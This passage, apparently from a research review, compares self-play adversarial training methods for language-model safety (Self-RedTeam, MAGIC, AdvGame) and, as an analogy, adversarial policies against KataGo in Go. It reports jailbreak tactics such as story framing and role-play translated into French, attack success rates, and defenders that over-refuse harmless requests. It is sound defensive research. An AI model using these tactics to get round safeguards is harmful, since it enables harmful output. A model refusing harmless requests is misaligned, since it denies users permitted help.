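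Differences between the starting attackers may explain part of this disagreement. Wen and colleagues froze an attacker that had already learned from examples of 20 strategies, whereas the one in AdvGame had learned only a format. An attacker that starts with many strategies has less to gain from further training. In MAGIC, letting the attacker adapt seems to have helped mainly by making the defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

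### Attack diversity

The variety of attacks in training gives a rough idea of how much of the space of prompts the defender has practised on. Liu and colleagues took about 250 attacks from the end of a self-play run and about 250 from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. They used GPT-4o to label each attack with its main tactic, from a published list of 35.

Against the fixed defender, 86.3% of attacks embedded the request in a detailed story or setting. The attacker kept using this tactic because it continued to work against a defender that did not change. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8% of attacks.

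To summarise the whole distribution, Liu and colleagues compute its entropy,

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the share of attacks that use each tactic. The effective number of tactics is 2^H, which equals k when an attacker uses k tactics equally often. It was 1.9 for the attacker with a fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play.

Self-play therefore more than doubled the variety, but 4.6 is still a small fraction of the 35 tactics. The five most common tactics accounted for 99.2% of the self-play attacks, so only about two attacks in the sample used any of the other thirty. The list of tactics comes from the same project as WildJailbreak, so the gaps in self-play's coverage of that list may help explain why so many of WildJailbreak's disguised requests still worked.

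The measure can err in both directions. The sample covers only the last few steps, so it may miss other tactics the attacker used earlier in the run. A defender that has seen a tactic may also still fail on a new version of it. Counting tactics also misses combinations, which Wen and colleagues observed in MAGIC when their attacker learned to write a request as role-play and then translate it into French.

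### Leaving the neighbourhood and leaving the game

An outside attacker can use an attack that the rules of the training game allowed but the training attacker never reached, outside the neighbourhood of the attacks met in training. It can also use an attack that the rules gave the training attacker no way to produce.

The disguised WildJailbreak requests are possible attacks in Self-RedTeam's game, because each is a single message that the training attacker could have written, and the same classifier judges the reply. A defender at the equilibrium in the theorem would answer all of them safely. The 7B defender failed on 48.9% of them, so it is far from that equilibrium, though it may still be close to a local solution. PAIR and AutoDAN also send single messages, so most of their successes probably have the same explanation, although other judges scored them.

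X-Teaming attacks through multi-turn conversations, which the Self-RedTeam game does not include. A round of Self-RedTeam consists of one prompt and one reply, and the judge scores only that reply. In a longer conversation, the defender's earlier answers become part of its input. The attacker can also divide the harm among several answers, none of which would look harmful by itself. Even a global equilibrium of the single-turn game would not cover such attacks, because it is defined only over the moves that the game allows. More single-turn training might happen to help, but for a guarantee the developer would have to add conversations to the game and judge each one as a whole.

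MAGIC's multi-turn results are harder to classify. Wen and colleagues say they extended their game to several turns by changing the attacker's instructions, without first training the attacker on multi-turn examples. If the defender was trained on multi-turn conversations in this game, the 85.4% success rate may partly reflect poor exploration within the game.

The boundary is less sharp for AdvGame, which uses a penalty to steer the attacker towards readable text. Paulus and colleagues tested the AdvGame defender against both readable and unreadable attacks.

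| Attack on Qwen 7B | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (readable) | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP (readable) | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG (often unreadable) | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame's defender is much stronger than Self-RedTeam's against readable attacks, but slightly weaker against GCG. The penalty on AdvGame's attacker discourages unreadable strings without forbidding them, but in practice it keeps them out of training. Paulus and colleagues suggest catching such strings with a separate filter that detects improbable text.

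Attackers who adapt to a defence usually succeed more often than fixed tests suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the 12.

The tests of Self-RedTeam and MAGIC include attackers that revise their prompts in response to the defender. But none of these tests trains a new attacking model from scratch against the frozen defender, which would most closely match the attacker's side of the min-max formula. Researchers have run that experiment on programs that play Go.

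### Self-play champions in Go

Go makes it possible to tell the two explanations apart because its rules are fixed. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, so it can't act outside the game. The game is zero-sum, and no judge has to decide whether an attack succeeded.

KataGo is the strongest openly available Go program. It learned by playing against itself, and before each move it searches through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, and more visits make it stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a new opponent to beat it. The opponent could query KataGo's network but not see its weights or compute gradients through it.

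Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing too early. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. They then blocked the trick with a fixed rule about passing and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. The new adversary won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

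The adversaries were poor Go players that even amateurs could beat. They beat KataGo because they had found situations that it still misjudged after its self-play training. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, where no such adversary could exist. KataGo's training produced superhuman play but did not reach that equilibrium.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with these rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained versions. The December 2023 version never lost to the original ring adversary, but it lost to adversaries that had trained further against it. Tseng and colleagues also tried their own defence, training the defender and the attacker in turn for nine rounds.

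| Defender | Adversary | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick without rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

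In the trick without rings, the adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating the board stops KataGo from recapturing.

During the nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With 256 visits, it quickly learned to beat that adversary more than 95% of the time. It also kept beating the earlier ones because its training data still included games against them, so it avoided the forgetting seen in the polynomial game. However, a separately trained adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. That adversary used less than 5% of the defender's training computation and had never played the defender's intermediate versions.

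Some of the intermediate defenders were less robust than they had looked against the adversaries from their own rounds. The adversaries trained against the fifth, sixth and eighth versions won relatively few games, but the adversary from the ninth round beat all three defenders. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had become stuck during training.

Most of the reliable attacks were still ring attacks that differed in the size and position of the ring or in the stones inside it. To a human player, these differences are minor and don't make the attack much harder to stop, but the defender's network did not generalise smoothly from one variation to the next. An attack that a human would consider similar to the training attacks can therefore still beat the network.

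Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. The new program reached professional strength but still lost to ring attacks. They suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning does little to make a program explore, and they suggest that this leaves training "stuck in local equilibria". This is a conjecture, and win rates alone can't show whether KataGo's weights satisfy any formal definition of a local solution.

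### The case for co-training

Supporters of co-training can still argue that it makes models safer despite these failures. In MAGIC's tests on the 7B model, the average success rate over the undisguised requests and the five outside attacks fell from 50% to 27% for MAGIC's defender and to 35% for Self-RedTeam's. The improvement extends to GCG, which produces text very unlike what the training attackers wrote. An attacker who gets only a few attempts, or who copies a known jailbreak from the internet, will fail more often against these models.

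Self-RedTeam's gain also doesn't come mainly from refusing everything, since the Llama model trained with it still answered 94.8% of XSTest's harmless requests. Liu and colleagues also tested a method that trains against changes to a model's internal activations. It cut attack success on HarmBench's disguised requests to 2.3%, compared with 13.8% for Self-RedTeam, but the model answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless requests. AdvGame made Llama refuse more harmless requests. In tests by Paulus and colleagues, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak requests that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

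In Go, nine rounds of training made the defender harder to beat when it had time to search. The separately trained adversary learned to win at 256 visits sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the original KataGo. Training it to win at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much computation, largely because training games with more search take more computation to play. Training the final attacker from the nine rounds to win 42% of games at 65,536 visits took about a quarter of the computation used to train the defender. The original adversary had won 72% against a defender that had far more search but not the extra training, so the training gave some protection but did not remove the weakness.
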